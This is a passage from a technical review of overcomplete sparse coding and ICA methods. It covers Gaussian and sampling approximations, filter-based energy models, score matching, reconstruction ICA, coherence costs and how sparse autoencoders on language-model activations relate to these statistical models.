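The first term has the same form as Olshausen and Field's rule. The second term reflects uncertainty about the code and, on its own, shrinks the dictionary.

Olshausen and Field's algorithm replaces the posterior with a single point at its peak, so the MAP code ŝ takes the place of s̄ and C becomes zero. Because the AC term is missing, the elements grow and need rescaling, which controls their lengths but does not supply the rest of the term. In the three-element example, the algorithm leaves a₂ and a₃ unchanged when x = (1, 0) because their MAP coefficients are zero, whereas the exact gradient also includes contributions from codes that use them.

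### The Gaussian approximation

Lewicki and Sejnowski approximate the posterior by a Gaussian centred on the MAP code. Its covariance is H⁻¹, where H is the matrix of second derivatives of the negative log posterior at the peak:

H = AᵀA/σ² + B.

B is diagonal and holds the second derivatives of −log p(sᵢ). The integral of a Gaussian has a closed form, so the log-likelihood is approximately

log p(ŝ) − ‖x − Aŝ‖²/(2σ²) − ½ log det H,

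plus a constant. The last term measures the volume around the peak and takes over the role of the determinant in ICA. Lewicki and Olshausen's gradient is then proportional to

(x − Aŝ)ŝᵀ − AH⁻¹,

which is the exact expression with ŝ in place of s̄ and H⁻¹ in place of C. They leave out a further correction for the way the curvature of the prior changes with ŝ. They conjecture that it has little to do with the volume, and report that learning is more stable without it.

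Multiplying the gradient on the left by AAᵀ gives a more stable form of the rule,

ΔA ∝ A(φ(ŝ)ŝᵀ − AᵀAH⁻¹/σ²),

where φ is the negative derivative of the log prior, as before. If A is square and invertible, AᵀA/σ² dominates H as the noise shrinks, so the last term approaches the identity matrix I and the rule becomes natural-gradient ICA.

Lewicki and Sejnowski also use the identity for overcomplete dictionaries, which avoids inverting a matrix for every data point. But AᵀA then has rank n, so AᵀAH⁻¹ has rank at most n and can't be close to an m × m identity. Lewicki and Olshausen say the simplification often works well but can fail, and they derive a more accurate substitute.

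For the three-element dictionary with Laplacian coefficients and no noise, the true coefficients have an average absolute value of 1, but the MAP coefficients average only 0.75, because the MAP code is the one with the smallest penalty. At the true dictionary, the average of Aφ(ŝ)ŝᵀ is 1.125A. The simplified rule therefore stops at a dictionary whose elements have the right directions but are 12.5% too long.

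Lewicki and Sejnowski saw something similar when they mixed three and then four sources into two channels. Starting from random unit vectors, the learning rule usually converged in fewer than 20 iterations. The learned directions always matched the true ones, but the lengths were less precise, which they suspected was due to the approximation. They also point out that even the right dictionary can't fully separate the sources, because mixing them into fewer channels loses information. The dictionary may therefore be identifiable even though the coefficients of each data point remain uncertain.

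### The kink in the Laplacian prior

The Gaussian approximation requires the second derivative of the log prior. For a Laplacian prior, the log density is linear in |s|, so this derivative is zero everywhere except at s = 0, where |s| has a kink and the derivative does not exist. MAP codes under this prior set many coefficients to exactly zero, so the peak usually lies on a kink. Ignoring the kinks would make B zero and H singular, so the Gaussian would have infinite volume.

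Lewicki and Sejnowski avoid this by replacing the slope of the penalty, θ sign(s), with θ tanh(βs). The second derivative at zero is then θβ. Increasing β brings the smoothed prior closer to the Laplacian, but it also narrows the fitted Gaussian, even though the posterior it approximates hardly changes.

For large β and little noise, a typical data point has n active coefficients and m − n zeros. Each zero adds the same constant to log det H. Apart from constants, the approximate log-likelihood becomes

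log p(ŝ) − log|det Aₐ|,

where Aₐ contains only the n active elements. This is the ICA log-likelihood of a complete dictionary, except that the choice of dictionary varies from one data point to the next. It explains why the method behaves like ICA, but also what it omits. The volume along the directions that x leaves undetermined is treated as constant. In the three-element example, this volume, measured in t and relative to the height of the peak, is 2/3 at the origin and approaches 2 for large inputs midway between two elements.

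The constants matter when we compare dictionaries of different sizes. Adding an unused element of length zero should leave the likelihood unchanged. With θ = 1, the Gaussian approximation instead multiplies the likelihood by ½√(2π/β) for each such element. This lowers the log-likelihood by 1.3 bits per element when β = 10 and by 3.0 bits when β = 100. The error grows as β increases and the smoothed function gets closer to the Laplacian.

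### Sampling from the posterior

Sampling avoids the Gaussian assumption by averaging the gradient over codes drawn from the posterior. This is most useful for very sparse priors, because the posterior can then have several peaks and a single Gaussian can fit only one. For example, if the three-element dictionary has a Cauchy prior, with density proportional to 1/(1 + s²), and x = (5, 0), the posterior has one peak near (4.90, 0.10, −0.10) and another, about a twentieth as high, near (0.57, 4.43, −4.43).

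*Learning Sparse Codes with a Mixture-of-Gaussians Prior* (Olshausen and Millman) uses a prior that makes sampling easier. Each coefficient is either inactive, with a narrow Gaussian distribution around zero, or active, with a wide one. Once we know which coefficients are active, all the distributions are Gaussian, so we can compute the integral over the coefficients' values exactly. This leaves only a sum over the 2ᵐ combinations of active and inactive coefficients.

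The algorithm explores these combinations by Gibbs sampling, which resamples one variable at a time while holding the others fixed. Deciding whether to switch a coefficient on or off takes little computation. Updating the covariance takes more, but is needed only after a switch. Olshausen and Millman expected a small number of samples to be enough because few combinations have appreciable probability, and they used 40 passes over the coefficients for each average.

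The same algorithm learns the widths of the Gaussians and how often each coefficient is active, so sparsity need not be fixed in advance. In one run on natural images, each coefficient started with three Gaussians, spaced so that the prior was flatter than a Gaussian. The outer two moved to the centre during training and the prior became sparse. When a prior with two separate peaks was imposed instead, the dictionary elements were no longer localised and oriented.

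*Training sparse natural image models with a fast Gibbs sampler* (Theis, Sohl-Dickstein and Bethge) extends this approach to noise-free models and richer priors. It adds m − n coordinates, z, that specify which of the exact codes for x is chosen. In the three-element example, z is a single number that plays the role of t. The prior on each coefficient is a mixture of ten zero-mean Gaussians with different variances.

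The sampler alternates between two steps. Given a variance for each coefficient, the distribution of z is Gaussian, so the algorithm draws all its coordinates together. Given z and x, every coefficient is known, so the algorithm can draw the variances independently. In a test on a twice-overcomplete image model, samples became nearly uncorrelated after about 26 seconds, compared with 64 seconds for the best general-purpose sampler tested.

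Running the sampler to convergence for every change in A would still take too long. Theis and colleagues start each round from the previous round's samples and take only two sampling steps before updating A. A small change in A changes the posterior only slightly, so the old samples remain a good starting point. They use the peak approximation only for initialisation, starting training with a dictionary from Olshausen and Field's algorithm.

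### The first test of overcomplete image codes

A better approximation to the integral also lets researchers test whether a larger dictionary describes the data better. The negative log-likelihood gives a lower bound on the number of bits needed to encode an image at a given precision. Lewicki and Olshausen used it to compare 64 and 128 elements on 8 × 8 image patches. They also measured the entropy of each coefficient separately.

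| Learned dictionary | Bits per pixel, from the likelihood | Bits per pixel, from coefficient entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Complete, 64 elements | 4.69 | 4.11 |
| Twice overcomplete, 128 elements | 6.28 | 6.81 |

The larger dictionary needed 34% more bits by the first measure and 66% more by the second. Each coefficient had lower entropy, about 3.4 bits against 4.1, but there were twice as many to encode. Lewicki and Olshausen suggest that the independence assumption becomes less accurate as elements are added, and that a Laplacian prior is not sparse enough for a code in which many coefficients are zero. They also mention errors in the approximate likelihood.

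The first two explanations could account for a lack of improvement, but not for such a large drop in likelihood. A dictionary of 128 elements can always match the likelihood of one with 64 by giving the extra elements length zero. If the larger dictionary appears worse, either the learning algorithm failed to find the best one or the likelihood estimate is wrong. Overfitting is a third possibility, but it is unlikely because new patches were drawn throughout training. The Gaussian approximation's penalty for unused elements is a plausible cause, but the size of that penalty depends on the smoothing.

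Lewicki and Olshausen checked their estimates on artificial images of independent Laplacian pixels. For the true dictionary, the likelihood gave 4.89 bits per pixel and the entropy gave 4.87. But that dictionary was complete and orthonormal, which is the easiest case for the Gaussian approximation at low noise, so the check provides little evidence about the approximation's accuracy with 128 elements.

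Other early comparisons were more favourable but also had limitations. Lewicki and Sejnowski's learned speech dictionary, with 128 elements for 64 samples, needed 2.19 bits per sample, compared with 3.86 for a Fourier dictionary of the same size. This supports learning the elements rather than using a fixed Fourier set, but it does not test whether 128 elements are better than 64. Lewicki and Sejnowski (2000) argue more generally in *Learning Overcomplete Representations* that extra elements can improve both the fit to the data and coding efficiency.

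Olshausen and Millman compared dictionaries of 48, 64, 96 and 128 elements. The overcomplete dictionaries gave shorter codes only at a precision well beyond the point where errors become invisible. They estimated code length by adding the entropies of the individual coefficients, which ignores any savings from dependence between them. In *Learning Sparse Image Codes using a Wavelet Pyramid Architecture*, Olshausen, Sallee and Lewicki found a modest gain for a wavelet dictionary with a third more coefficients than pixels. At a fixed number of bits, its signal-to-noise ratio was 11.9 decibels, against 11.2 for their complete learned dictionary. The advantage disappeared at higher compression.

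### How overcomplete should the dictionary be?

Berkes, Turner and Sahani, in *On Sparsity and Overcompleteness in Image Models*, estimated the number of dictionary elements from the data. They used a Student-t prior, whose tails become heavier as its degrees of freedom α decrease. The algorithm starts with more elements than it should need, and a second prior, on the elements' lengths, shrinks the unnecessary ones to zero. The marginal likelihood also integrates over possible dictionaries, which penalises needless complexity.

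They used two approximations because neither was suited to choosing both the number of elements and the sparsity. A variational method, which fits a simpler distribution to the posterior and gives a lower bound on the log-likelihood, was fast enough to choose the number of elements at a given sparsity. But its fitted distribution has a single peak, so the bound is loosest for the sparsest priors, which biases the choice towards less sparse ones. To choose the sparsity, they used annealed importance sampling, which gradually transforms samples from the prior into samples from the posterior and estimates the likelihood from their weights.

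Their first test had the same geometry as the example above, with three sources 60° apart in two dimensions. Starting from seven elements, the variational method recovered the correct three at every sparsity level except the sparsest, where it kept five. The variational bound was highest for a prior that was too close to a Gaussian, while the sampling estimate was highest near the true α of 2.5.

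For natural images, they reduced 9 × 9 patches to 36 dimensions and started with 108 elements. The algorithm kept only 1 to 1.3 times as many elements as dimensions. The estimated likelihood increased with sparsity throughout the range they tried, reaching its highest value at α = 2.09. They concluded that the best model was very sparse but only slightly overcomplete, and that much larger dictionaries may overfit.

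To test whether the method was biased against large dictionaries, they trained dictionaries of known size on images and generated artificial data from them. The method recovered the size accurately up to twice overcomplete and underestimated it somewhat between 2.5 and 3 times, a bias too small to explain a result of 1.3. The prior is a more serious limitation. The Student-t family uses one parameter to control both the peak and the tails, and at low α it predicts extreme values that real images may not contain. In a talk of the same name, Berkes, Turner and Sahani (2007) reported that a second family of priors also led to a modest number of elements, though it fitted images less well.

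Theis and colleagues found that the answer changes when the model can learn the shape of each coefficient's distribution. With a fixed Laplacian prior, most of the extra elements shrank, leaving the dictionary barely overcomplete. With learned priors, the model used at least three times as many elements as dimensions. The learned distributions had a very narrow peak at zero and occasional large values, much like the prior with exact zeros considered earlier.

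The prior may have this effect because adding elements makes the modelled data more Gaussian unless the coefficients also become sparser. For m ≥ 3 evenly spaced elements in two dimensions, with independent, identically distributed coefficients, the excess kurtosis of x in any direction is 1.5/m times that of one coefficient. With Laplacian coefficients, it is 1.5 for three elements and 0.75 for six. A fixed Laplacian prior doesn't let the coefficients become sparser as elements are added, so it is poorly suited to heavy-tailed images when the dictionary is large.

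Theis and colleagues then measured the likelihood of new images. The average log-likelihoods for 8 × 8 patches are below. Higher values indicate a better fit.

| Model | Log-likelihood in bits per pixel |
|---|---|
| Gaussian | 0.96 |
| Complete dictionary | 1.25 |
| Twice overcomplete | 1.36 |
| Three times overcomplete | 1.38 |
| Four times overcomplete | 1.39 |
| Single multivariate Gaussian scale mixture | 1.41 |

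Doubling the number of elements added 0.11 bits per pixel to the log-likelihood, and doubling it again added only 0.03. The true gain over the complete model is probably at least this large, because the sampling method tends to underestimate the likelihood of the overcomplete models, while the complete model's likelihood needs no sampling. This is better evidence than the 1999 comparison, because the priors are more flexible and the estimates don't rely on a Gaussian posterior.

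Even the largest dictionary did worse than the model in the last row, which has very few parameters and no sparse dictionary. That model mixes Gaussians that differ only in overall scale, so all the coordinates of a patch tend to be large or small together. Eichhorn and colleagues had found a similar model better than complete ICA. Adding dictionary elements evidently does not make up for the dependence between coefficients that a factorial prior leaves out. Theis and colleagues propose giving groups of coefficients a joint distribution instead. An overcomplete model defined by filters, which does not assume independent coefficients, also fitted the images better.

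## Can ICA keep a linear encoder when features outnumber dimensions?

Extending ICA with an overcomplete dictionary keeps the coefficients independent but loses the linear encoder. Another extension keeps the linear encoder, s = Wx, and gives W more rows than columns. Computing the coefficients then takes one matrix multiplication per data point and avoids the integral over codes, but the outputs can no longer be independent, and the filters need not correspond to the dictionary that produced the data. In tests with a known dictionary, such methods recover it if it has up to about twice as many elements as dimensions and each data point uses many of them. They fail on larger dictionaries and on very sparse codes, where sparse coding still works.

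### A density defined by filters

Choose a penalty S, such as |u| or log cosh u, and let

p(x) = exp(−S(w₁·x) − … − S(wₘ·x)) / Z(W).

Dividing by Z(W), the integral of the numerator over all x, makes the density integrate to one. A point is probable if most filters respond weakly to it. *Energy-Based Models for Sparse Overcomplete Representations* (Teh, Welling and colleagues, 2003) calls the sum of penalties the energy of x, so low energy means high probability. *A New View of ICA* (Hinton, Welling and colleagues) had already proposed this interpretation of ICA because it suggested a simple overcomplete version.

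If W is square and invertible, Z is a constant divided by |det W|, and the model is ordinary ICA with A = W⁻¹. A tall W has no determinant, and Z generally has no closed form.

The two overcomplete models can even rank the same points in opposite orders of probability density. Take the unit vectors at 0°, 60° and 120°, with a Laplacian prior or penalty. Used as dictionary elements, they give points along an element a higher density than points midway between two elements, by a factor of 1.5 at distance 5 from the origin. Used as filters, they give the midway points the higher density, by a factor of 3.8 at the same distance. A point along the first vector needs only one dictionary element, but all three filters have nonzero outputs for it, in the proportions 1, 0.5 and −0.5. A point at 30° is perpendicular to the third filter, so one output is zero and the sum of absolute outputs is smaller.

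Researchers call the dictionary version a synthesis model and the filter version an analysis model. Sparsity in a synthesis model means each data point is a combination of a few dictionary elements, while in an analysis model it means each data point is exactly or nearly perpendicular to many filters. The two descriptions are equivalent when W is complete and there is no noise.

### Why the outputs become dependent

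The outputs of the three filters always satisfy u₁ − u₂ + u₃ = 0, so any two determine the third. In general, the outputs of m filters lie in an n-dimensional subspace, so most combinations of values never occur.

Teh and colleagues show where the dependence comes from by describing an impractical way to sample from the model. The method draws all the outputs independently from densities proportional to exp(−S(u)), then rejects the draw unless some x could have produced it. In the example, it keeps only draws with u₁ − u₂ + u₃ exactly zero. They call this effect "rejecting-away", by analogy with explaining away in the dictionary model.

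| Model | Coefficients before x is known | Coefficients given x |
|---|---|---|
| Complete, no noise | Independent | Fixed |
| Overcomplete dictionary | Independent | Dependent |
| Overcomplete filters | Dependent | Fixed |

The filter model is also a larger, complete ICA model with m − n extra input dimensions, conditioned on those extra inputs being zero. The larger model extends each filter into the extra dimensions so that the enlarged filter matrix is invertible, and any such extension gives exactly the density above. The larger model's sources are independent, but conditioning on the extra inputs makes them dependent.

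The filter model makes it easy to code a data point but hard to generate one. Generation is easy in the dictionary model, where one draws coefficients and adds up the weighted elements, but coding is hard. Teh and colleagues recommend the dictionary model for separating mixed sounds, where the sources really are independent, and note that their own model cannot recover more sound sources than there are microphones. For describing the density of images or extracting useful features, they see no prior reason to prefer independent sources.

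Infomax gives yet another answer in the overcomplete case. Shriki and colleagues extended it by maximising the entropy of m squashed outputs of an n-dimensional input. The outputs lie on a curved n-dimensional surface inside the m-dimensional cube, and Teh and colleagues show that

H(y) = −(divergence from the data to the model) + log(volume of the surface).

In the complete case, the surface fills the unit cube, so its volume is 1 and only the likelihood term remains. In the overcomplete case, infomax also rewards filters that enlarge the surface, even if the fit doesn't improve.

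In *Topographic Product Models Applied To Natural Scene Statistics*, Osindero, Welling and Hinton (2005) studied a version in which each filter contributes the penalty α log(1 + u²/2), the negative log of a Student-t density. They describe it as formally equivalent to ICA with Student-t priors when there are as many filters as input dimensions, and "essentially different" from overcomplete ICA when there are more.

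### Learning without the normalising constant

Maximising the likelihood requires the gradient of log Z. For one data point, with φ the derivative of S, the gradient of log p(x) with respect to W is

−φ(u)xᵀ + E_model[φ(u)xᵀ],

where the second term averages over data drawn from the model itself. In complete ICA this average is the determinant term, (Wᵀ)⁻¹. With a tall W, one has to estimate it by sampling, and a sampler may need many steps before its output follows the model's distribution.

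Teh and colleagues used Hinton's contrastive divergence, which starts the sampler at the data points and runs it for only a few steps. If the samples consistently drift away from the data in some direction, the model assigns too much probability there, and the update corrects this. The method gives a biased gradient, so they tested it on a complete problem with a known answer, 16 music recordings mixed into 16 channels. Over 100 runs, contrastive divergence with one sampling step per update was as accurate as learning from exact samples of the model. Bell and Sejnowski's exact gradient did slightly better than both. These results support contrastive divergence only for complete problems, where it isn't needed because the exact gradient is available.

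Teh and colleagues then trained 768 filters on image patches of 16 × 16 pixels, three times as many filters as dimensions. Most of the filters were localised, oriented wave patterns, but 19 were not localised. As they point out, this shows that sparse, overcomplete image features do not require iterative inference. But these features are filters for a density model, and the experiment gives no evidence that they match the components that generated the images.

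Score matching avoids Z altogether. Hyvärinen (2005), in *Estimation of Non-Normalized Statistical Models by Score Matching*, compares the gradients of the log densities with respect to x instead of the densities themselves. Since Z does not depend on x, it disappears from the gradient. The method minimises

½ E‖∇log p(x) − ∇log p_data(x)‖²,

with the average taken over the data. This seems to require the unknown density of the data, but that density enters only through a constant and a cross term, and integration by parts turns the cross term into a derivative of the model's gradient. For the filter model the objective becomes, up to a constant,

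E[½‖φ(u₁)w₁ + … + φ(uₘ)wₘ‖² − ‖w₁‖²φ′(u₁) − … − ‖wₘ‖²φ′(uₘ)].

For one filter in one dimension and the Gaussian penalty u²/2, the objective is ½w⁴E[x²] − w². It is smallest at w² = 1/E[x²], the maximum-likelihood answer. The first term is small when the log density is flat at the data points, so on its own it would shrink the filters to zero. The second term prevents this because it is lower when the log density has sharp peaks there. The penalty needs a smooth derivative, so log cosh is suitable but the absolute value is not.

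If the data follow the model and the algorithm finds the global minimum, the score matching estimate converges to the true parameters as the sample grows. Hyvärinen tested this on complete ICA with four logistic sources and between 500 and 16,000 data points. Score matching was slightly less accurate than maximum likelihood, but slightly more accurate when the true sources were Laplacian and both methods still assumed logistic ones.

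Hyvärinen trained 200 filters on image patches with 63 effective dimensions and checked for duplicates by computing each filter's largest absolute cosine with any other, which was always below 0.5. This check measures redundancy directly, but the consistency theorem does not cover recovery of an overcomplete dictionary. The filter model with m > n does not describe data generated from such a dictionary, where the coefficients are independent.

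### Reconstruction ICA

A simpler approach drops the probability model. After whitening, standard ICA can minimise the average penalty on the outputs subject to WWᵀ = I, which makes the filters orthonormal. A tall W cannot satisfy this constraint, because n dimensions have room for only n perpendicular filters. In 2011 Le, Karpenko and colleagues, in *ICA with Reconstruction Cost for Efficient Overcomplete Feature Learning*, replaced the constraint with a reconstruction error. Their method minimises the average of

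‖x − WᵀWx‖² + λ(S(w₁·x) + … + S(wₘ·x)).

The encoder computes Wx, and the decoder multiplies the result by Wᵀ. Here λ weights sparsity, as in the SAE loss. Le and colleagues weight the reconstruction error instead, so letting their weight go to infinity corresponds to letting λ go to zero.

Two lemmas connect this objective to ICA. The first is that, on whitened data, the average reconstruction error equals ‖WᵀW − I‖², the sum of the squared entries of WᵀW − I. Let M = WᵀW − I, so the error vector is Mx. Its average squared length is the trace of M E[xxᵀ] Mᵀ. Whitening makes E[xxᵀ] the identity, so this trace is the sum of the squared entries of M.

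The second lemma swaps the order of multiplication:

‖WᵀW − I‖² = ‖WWᵀ − I‖² + n − m.

On whitened data, reconstruction error is, up to a constant, a penalty on squared dot products between different filters and on squared filter lengths that differ from 1. This is because WᵀW and WWᵀ have the same trace, as do their squares, and the entries of WWᵀ are the dot products between filters.

If m is at most n, letting λ approach zero forces the penalty on the filters to its minimum, which makes the filters orthonormal. Among orthonormal filters, the remaining term selects those with the sparsest outputs, which is the standard ICA problem. This result depends on whitened data, having no more filters than dimensions, and taking the limit in λ.

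Without whitening, the limit for a complete W still gives orthonormal filters, because only they reconstruct every x exactly. But the true filters are orthonormal only if the dictionary is. In the running two-element example, setting the filters equal to the dictionary elements gives outputs 3 and 5 for x = (3, 4), which reconstruct it as (6, 4). Le and colleagues report that their method learns clean-looking filters from raw image patches, where ordinary ICA learns noisy ones. This is useful in practice, but the lemmas do not cover unwhitened data, and the filters need not be ICA filters.

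Matching the other two methods requires different conditions. A tied-weight autoencoder, whose decoder is the transpose of its encoder, has the same objective if its activation function is linear, it has no biases, and it uses the same sparsity penalty. Sparse coding has the same objective if the dictionary is Wᵀ, the codes are set to Wx, and the constraint on the lengths of the dictionary elements is ignored. These two results hold for any m and for unwhitened data. The sparse coding result is less informative than it sounds, though, because fixing the codes at Wx removes the optimisation for each data point that lets sparse coding use an overcomplete dictionary well.

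The SAEs that researchers train on language models break nearly every condition in the chain that leads from an autoencoder to ICA.

| Condition | Typical SAE |
|---|---|
| Whitened data | Activations that are not whitened |
| Linear activation | ReLU or another nonlinear function |
| No biases | Learned offsets in the encoder and decoder |
| Decoder equal to the encoder's transpose | Tied weights for Cunningham and colleagues, separate weights for Bricken and colleagues |
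| No more features than dimensions | Up to 256 times as many for Bricken and colleagues |
| λ approaching zero | A fixed, positive sparsity weight |

Some of these departures are easy to undo by whitening the activations or tying the weights. But even a linear, tied, bias-free autoencoder on whitened data stops being ICA when the number of features m exceeds the number of dimensions n, because exact reconstruction then requires WᵀW = I, which no longer makes the filters perpendicular.

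The main practical advantage of reconstruction ICA is speed. Le and colleagues used it to learn six times as many filters as dimensions from 20,000 patches of 16 × 16 pixels in about one hour, whereas score matching took two days. With 1,600 features, their method classified 52.9% of the STL-10 images correctly, compared with 51.5% for the best published result at the time, a difference within the error bars. They did not test whether the method could find a known overcomplete dictionary.

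### Duplicate filters cost nothing

Livezey, Bujan and Sommer (2019), in *Learning Overcomplete, Low Coherence Dictionaries with Linear Inference*, object that the reconstruction cost does not prevent duplicate filters once m exceeds n. Their simplest example uses four filters in the plane that form two orthonormal bases, one along the axes and the other rotated from it by an angle θ.

Each filter in the second basis has cosines of size cos θ and sin θ with the two filters in the first. Their squares add up to 1, so the squared cosines over all four cross pairs add up to 2 at every angle. At θ = 0 the second basis is a copy of the first, and at θ = 45° the filters are as spread out as they can be. Both arrangements have the same reconstruction error, which is the lowest that four unit-length filters can achieve. If we shorten all the filters to length 0.707, both reconstruct every x perfectly.

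Livezey and colleagues prove that whenever the number of filters m is a whole multiple of the number of dimensions n, stacking copies of one orthonormal basis gives a global minimum of the cost with coherence 1. Rotating any of the copies leaves the cost unchanged. For 64 filters in 32 dimensions, the squared cosines between each filter and the other 63 must add up to 1 on average at a minimum. One exact duplicate and 62 perpendicular filters satisfy this, and so would 63 filters with cosines of 0.126, so the cost is the same for both because it depends only on the sum of squares.

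The sparsity term can favour the copies instead of separating them. Suppose each data point is plus or minus one of four elements, at 0°, 45°, 90° and 135°, all equally common. Any four unit-length filters that minimise the reconstruction cost in the plane form two orthonormal bases. With an absolute-value penalty and λ close to zero, the method minimises the total penalty of the two bases, and each basis can be chosen independently. The bases at 0° and 45° each have an average penalty of 1.207, the lowest possible. The true dictionary, which consists of these two bases, therefore has the same total penalty as two copies of either one.

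The tie disappears if the elements at 0° and 90° are slightly more common, each accounting for 30% of the data points while the other two account for 20% each. The average penalty is then 2.414 for the true dictionary and 2.331 for two copies of the axes, so reconstruction ICA selects the duplicates. Noise-free sparse coding selects the true dictionary on the same data. Its average penalty is 1 with the true dictionary, which can rebuild every point from one element, and 1.166 with the axes alone.

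If the lengths in this example were not fixed, an absolute-value penalty would be lower with one basis switched off, since a single basis of length 1 reconstructs the data with a smaller total output than two bases of length 0.707. Le and colleagues noticed that some filters can shrink to zero in the overcomplete case and added a constraint on the filters' lengths to prevent it. The constraint keeps the extra filters in use but does not ensure that they differ from the others.

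Duplicates also appear on real data. Livezey and colleagues trained 128 filters on whitened 8 × 8 image patches, matching sparsity across the costs they compared. With the reconstruction cost, about 8 of the 8,128 pairs of filters were nearly identical. The filters still looked much like those from other methods and covered positions, orientations and scales similarly. Le and colleagues had concluded from a plot of peak frequencies and orientations that their filters did not degenerate. Measuring the cosines between filters, as Hyvärinen did, can rule out duplicates, which such a plot cannot do.

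### Costs that separate the filters

Livezey and colleagues propose replacing the squared cosines with a cost that rises more steeply as two filters line up. The simplest option raises the cosines to the fourth power. Another, the Coulomb cost, treats filters as electric charges that repel each other and sums 1/√(1 − cos²) − 1 over pairs. Subtracting 1 makes the term zero for perpendicular filters. The table gives the totals over the four cross pairs in the two-basis example, omitting constant factors.

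| Angle between the bases | Largest cosine | Squared cosines | Fourth powers | Coulomb cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 1 | 2 | 2 | Infinite |
| 15° | 0.97 | 2 | 1.75 | 5.80 |
| 30° | 0.87 | 2 | 1.25 | 2.31 |
| 45° | 0.71 | 2 | 1 | 1.66 |

Hyvärinen and Inki's older random prior sums −log(1 − cos²) and also becomes infinite for duplicates. But for small cosines, this cost and the Coulomb cost both behave like the squared cosine. Livezey and colleagues suspected that this favors making some pairs exactly perpendicular while leaving others closer together, so they tested "flattened" versions with the quadratic term removed.

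They first minimised each cost without any data, using 64 filters in 32 dimensions. When the filters started as two slightly noisy copies of an orthonormal basis, the squared cost left the copies almost aligned, while the alternatives pushed them apart. The fourth-power and flattened costs gave the lowest coherence, slightly above the theoretical minimum.

A dictionary can have low coherence and still be wrong, because a coherence penalty applies to every pair of filters, including pairs whose true features are similar. If two true features have a cosine similarity of 0.8, a strong penalty will bias the learned filters further apart than the features are. Testing whether a learned dictionary is correct requires data generated from a known one.

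### Recovering a known dictionary

Livezey and colleagues generated noise-free data in 32 dimensions from overcomplete dictionaries with low coherence. For each data point, they chose k elements at random, gave them Laplacian coefficients and set the rest to zero. They used ten times as many data points as there were entries in the dictionary matrix, or 20,480 for 64 elements. They varied both k and the number of elements.

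They compared sparse coding, score matching and linear ICA with each of the coherence costs. They ran every method from 10 random initialisations and tried a range of sparsity weights for the methods that had one. They paired each learned filter with a true dictionary element to get the best overall match, then measured error as the median angle between pairs, scaled so that 0 meant perfect recovery and 1 meant a match no better than with an unrelated dictionary.

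With 64 elements and k = 12, every method recovered the dictionary well at its best setting, though score matching and the squared cost did slightly worse than the rest. As the number of elements grew, the squared cost failed sooner than the other coherence costs, and score matching also worked over a narrower range. When there were more than about twice as many elements as dimensions, even the new costs began to fail, but sparse coding still recovered the dictionary.

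Sparse coding worked at every sparsity level they tried with 64 elements, but the linear methods, somewhat unexpectedly, failed when k, the number of active elements, was small and did better when it was larger. The new costs only modestly extended the range over which linear ICA worked. These costs performed almost identically, so preventing duplicates cannot be the whole problem.

Part of the difference arises because the data followed a synthesis model. Livezey and colleagues therefore ran a second test with data from an analysis model, where each point was perpendicular to a chosen number of filters. On this data, the linear methods performed more similarly, and the squared cost did no better than the other coherence costs and often did worse.

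### Why very sparse codes defeat a linear encoder

A linear encoder cannot produce the true codes in these tests, even with the right dictionary. In 32 dimensions, a data point can be perpendicular to at most 31 of the 64 filters if any 32 of them are linearly independent. At least 33 outputs are therefore nonzero, while the true code has only k nonzero coefficients. The method can still find the dictionary if the true elements are the filters with the smallest average output. Whether they are depends on the number of elements and on k.

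Suppose the 64 elements are spread evenly, so that every pair has a cosine of about 0.126 in absolute value. The squared cosines between any unit-length filter and the 64 elements add up to m/n = 2. A filter equal to a true element has a squared cosine of 1 with that element, so the element accounts for half the variance of the filter's output, and interference from the other 63 accounts for the rest. With ten times as many elements as dimensions, the filter's own element would account for a tenth. The excess kurtosis falls faster. If the coefficients are independent, the output has roughly (n/m)² times the excess kurtosis of one coefficient, or a quarter in this example.

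Comparing such a filter with one that is perpendicular to 31 of the elements shows the effect of k. The table gives rough estimates of the average absolute output, in units of the average size of an active coefficient. The estimates assume Gaussian values for the active coefficients and randomly scattered cosines for the last two filters.

| Active elements k | Filter equal to a true element | Filter perpendicular to 31 elements | Random filter |
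|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.14 | 0.10 | 0.14 |
| 3 | 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.28 |
| 6 | 0.38 | 0.39 | 0.42 |
| 12 | 0.56 | 0.59 | 0.60 |

At k = 1, the true filter is no better than a random one, and the perpendicular filter has a much smaller sparsity penalty because it gives exactly zero for almost half the data. At k = 12, about six of the elements that the perpendicular filter responds to are active in a typical data point, so it rarely gives zero, and the true filter has the lowest penalty. The estimated threshold between these two cases is about four active elements. The actual threshold also depends on the coherence penalty and on which perpendicular filters the algorithm finds, but the trend matches the experiments. When the data are very sparse, the sparsity penalty itself leads a linear method away from the dictionary.

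Sparse coding does not have this problem because it subtracts the contribution of the active elements before deciding whether others are needed. If x = a₁, the other filters output about 0.126 in absolute value, but the sparse code is exactly zero for those elements. By a standard theorem, minimising the sum of absolute coefficients recovers the true code when there is no noise and k is below ½(1 + 1/coherence). For a coherence of 0.126, this covers up to four active elements, the range in which the linear filters do worst.

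Learning the dictionary as well as the codes is harder, but it also has guarantees. *Learning Sparsely Used Overcomplete Dictionaries* (Agarwal, 2014) proves that, under certain conditions, alternating between absolute-value minimisation for the codes and least squares for the dictionary converges to the true dictionary and codes. The method needs a good starting point, which it gets by clustering the data.

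The recovery tests do not establish what an SAE can do. Livezey and colleagues used each filter as the estimate of a dictionary element, but an SAE can learn a separate decoder. Its ReLU and offsets can also remove weak interference that a linear encoder passes on.

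## What statistical model does a sparse autoencoder fit?

An SAE with a ReLU and an L1 penalty (on the sum of the absolute coefficients) corresponds to a noisy ICA model with exponentially distributed coefficients. However, SAE training scores a single code for each input, computed in one pass through a simple encoder, rather than maximising the likelihood of that model. Other activation functions imply different priors, and under the prior implied by the popular TopK function, the coefficients are not independent.

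### Reading the loss as a log probability

Suppose the noise is Gaussian with variance σ², and each coefficient is non-negative with density b exp(−bs). This is the exponential distribution with rate b and mean 1/b, and it has the shape of the positive half of a Laplacian. The negative log probability of x and s together is

‖x − As‖²/(2σ²) + b(s₁ + … + sₘ) + constant.

As with the Laplacian prior, multiplying by 2σ² gives the SAE loss of Bricken and colleagues, with λ = 2σ²b. The same model has λ = σ²b in code that halves the squared error, and λ = 2σ²b/n in code that averages the squared error over the n dimensions. The same λ can therefore correspond to quite different priors.

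λ also determines only the product of σ² and b. For example, λ = 1 fits a noise variance of 0.5 with a rate of 1, or a noise variance of 0.05 with a rate of 10. Maximum likelihood would estimate both from the data, while in SAE training someone chooses λ.

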